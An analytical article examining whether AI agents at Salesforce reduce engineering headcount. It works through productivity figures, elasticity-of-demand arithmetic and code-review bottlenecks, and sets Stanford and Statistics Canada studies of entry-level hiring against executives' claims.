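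Salesforce did cut deeply in customer support. Quartz reports that its support staff fell from 9,000 to 5,000, which Benioff attributed to AI agents. Inshorts mentions these 4,000 job losses right after Benioff's remarks on engineers, so readers could easily mistake them for engineering jobs.

### From more output to fewer engineers

The argument that agents will shrink the engineering organization is a simple division:

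engineers needed = software wanted ÷ software per engineer

If Salesforce wanted the same amount of software as a year earlier, estimates of how many engineers it would need would differ greatly depending on which of its productivity figures they were based on.

| Productivity figure | Gain | Engineers needed, starting from 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Benioff's estimate, December 2025 | 20% | 12,500 |
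| Merged pull requests, April 2026 | 79% | 8,400 |
| Completed work items, July 2026 | 90.5% | 7,900 |
| Effective Output, July 2026 | 200.3% | 5,000 |

Salesforce still has about 15,000 engineers. It may not have cut jobs yet, since companies rarely reorganize within months of a change in tools. But the gap is so large that at least one assumption behind the division is probably wrong.

The weakest assumption is that Salesforce wants a fixed amount of software. When something gets cheaper to make, people usually want more of it, and economists measure how much more by the elasticity of demand. If engineers' time is the only cost and the elasticity stays constant, then:

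engineers after ÷ engineers before = (productivity after ÷ productivity before)^(elasticity − 1)

With a 20% productivity gain, Salesforce would need about 13,700 engineers if the elasticity were 0.5, still 15,000 if it were 1, and about 16,400 if it were 1.5. The tool can therefore reduce or increase the number of engineering jobs, depending on how much extra software the company can use.

Support shrank and engineering didn't, perhaps because demand for support is more limited. Customers don't report twice as many problems because an agent answers faster, but software companies usually have a long list of features they haven't had time to build. Outlook Business quotes Benioff as telling the All-In podcast, "I can do things that I just could not do before."

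Salesforce's customers still have to want the extra features. Its revenue rose 13% in the quarter to October 2026, or about 8% without the $470 million that Informatica contributed. That growth is healthy but much smaller than the rise in pull requests. If customers don't pay for the extra features, Salesforce will eventually have less reason to keep paying engineers to build them. If the company finds its software harder to sell than to write, it would make sense to add salespeople while keeping the number of engineers flat.

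The division also equates measured output with real value. Needlessly long code can raise the Effective Output score, so the table's bottom row is the least believable. Benioff's 20% figure is undefined, but it is probably closer to what matters for staffing.

Engineers still have to plan features and review the code that agents write. Suppose a feature takes three hours to plan, five to code and two to review. Agents cut the coding to one hour, but the review now takes four because there is more code and its mistakes are harder to spot. The total falls from ten hours to eight, so the company would still need 12,000 of its 15,000 engineers to build the same features, even though coding is five times faster. Reviewers at Salesforce were already "drowning in volume" by the end of 2025, according to the company's *How We Got Our Engineers Using AI* (2025). Benioff has also acknowledged that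 the models can't work without human oversight, The American Bazaar reports.

This objection is stronger against the API migration's 18-fold speed-up than against the company-wide averages. Pull requests per developer should already reflect the time developers spend reviewing, because an engineer who reviews all day merges less of her own work. The averages leave out later work, such as repairing or extending code that nobody at the company understands well. If there is a lot of that work, Salesforce could cut engineers now and need them back in two years.

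It is easier to defend the weaker claim that AI may have kept Salesforce from adding some engineering jobs. The company's revenue grew 10% in the year to January 2026, and if its engineering staff had grown at the same rate, it would have had about 1,500 more engineers. AI may explain part of that gap. The people who would have filled those jobs never worked at Salesforce, so they don't appear in any layoff notice. Tech Times makes a similar point about companies in general, that beginners can be kept out of the profession even if no existing engineer is fired.

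### What studies of young workers can show

Three Stanford researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They didn't find widespread displacement of workers. Their 2025 study of the same question used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other employers. It compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so a struggling firm that cut jobs everywhere wouldn't produce a gap.

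A gap of 19% can open because employers hire fewer young people into exposed jobs, or because young people's employment grows faster elsewhere. It doesn't mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs were fired.

A hiring freeze alone can sharply reduce the number of young engineers. If Salesforce had 1,600 engineers aged 22 to 25, spread evenly across those four ages, and for a year it hired nobody that young and nobody left, 400 would turn 26 and the group would shrink by 25%. This would happen whether the company had stopped hiring because of AI or to improve its profit margin. Comparing jobs within the firm wouldn't separate the two causes, because Salesforce held back on hiring engineers while it expanded its sales force. The Stanford result therefore makes it more plausible that AI reduces entry-level hiring at companies like Salesforce, but it can't confirm Benioff's explanation for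 Salesforce itself.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affects the whole labor market. Executives' claims that AI led to a hiring freeze therefore warrant caution, since many companies were hiring fewer young people anyway. But a national average can easily miss an effect limited to software companies, and Canada's labor market is only a rough guide to hiring at a company based in San Francisco.

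The two findings are compatible if AI has reduced entry-level hiring in a few occupations and other causes have reduced it in many more. Salesforce could show which explanation applies to its own engineers by publishing the number of entry-level workers it hired each year since 2022, in engineering and in other departments. If entry-level engineering hiring had already collapsed in 2023, AI agents couldn't have been the original cause.
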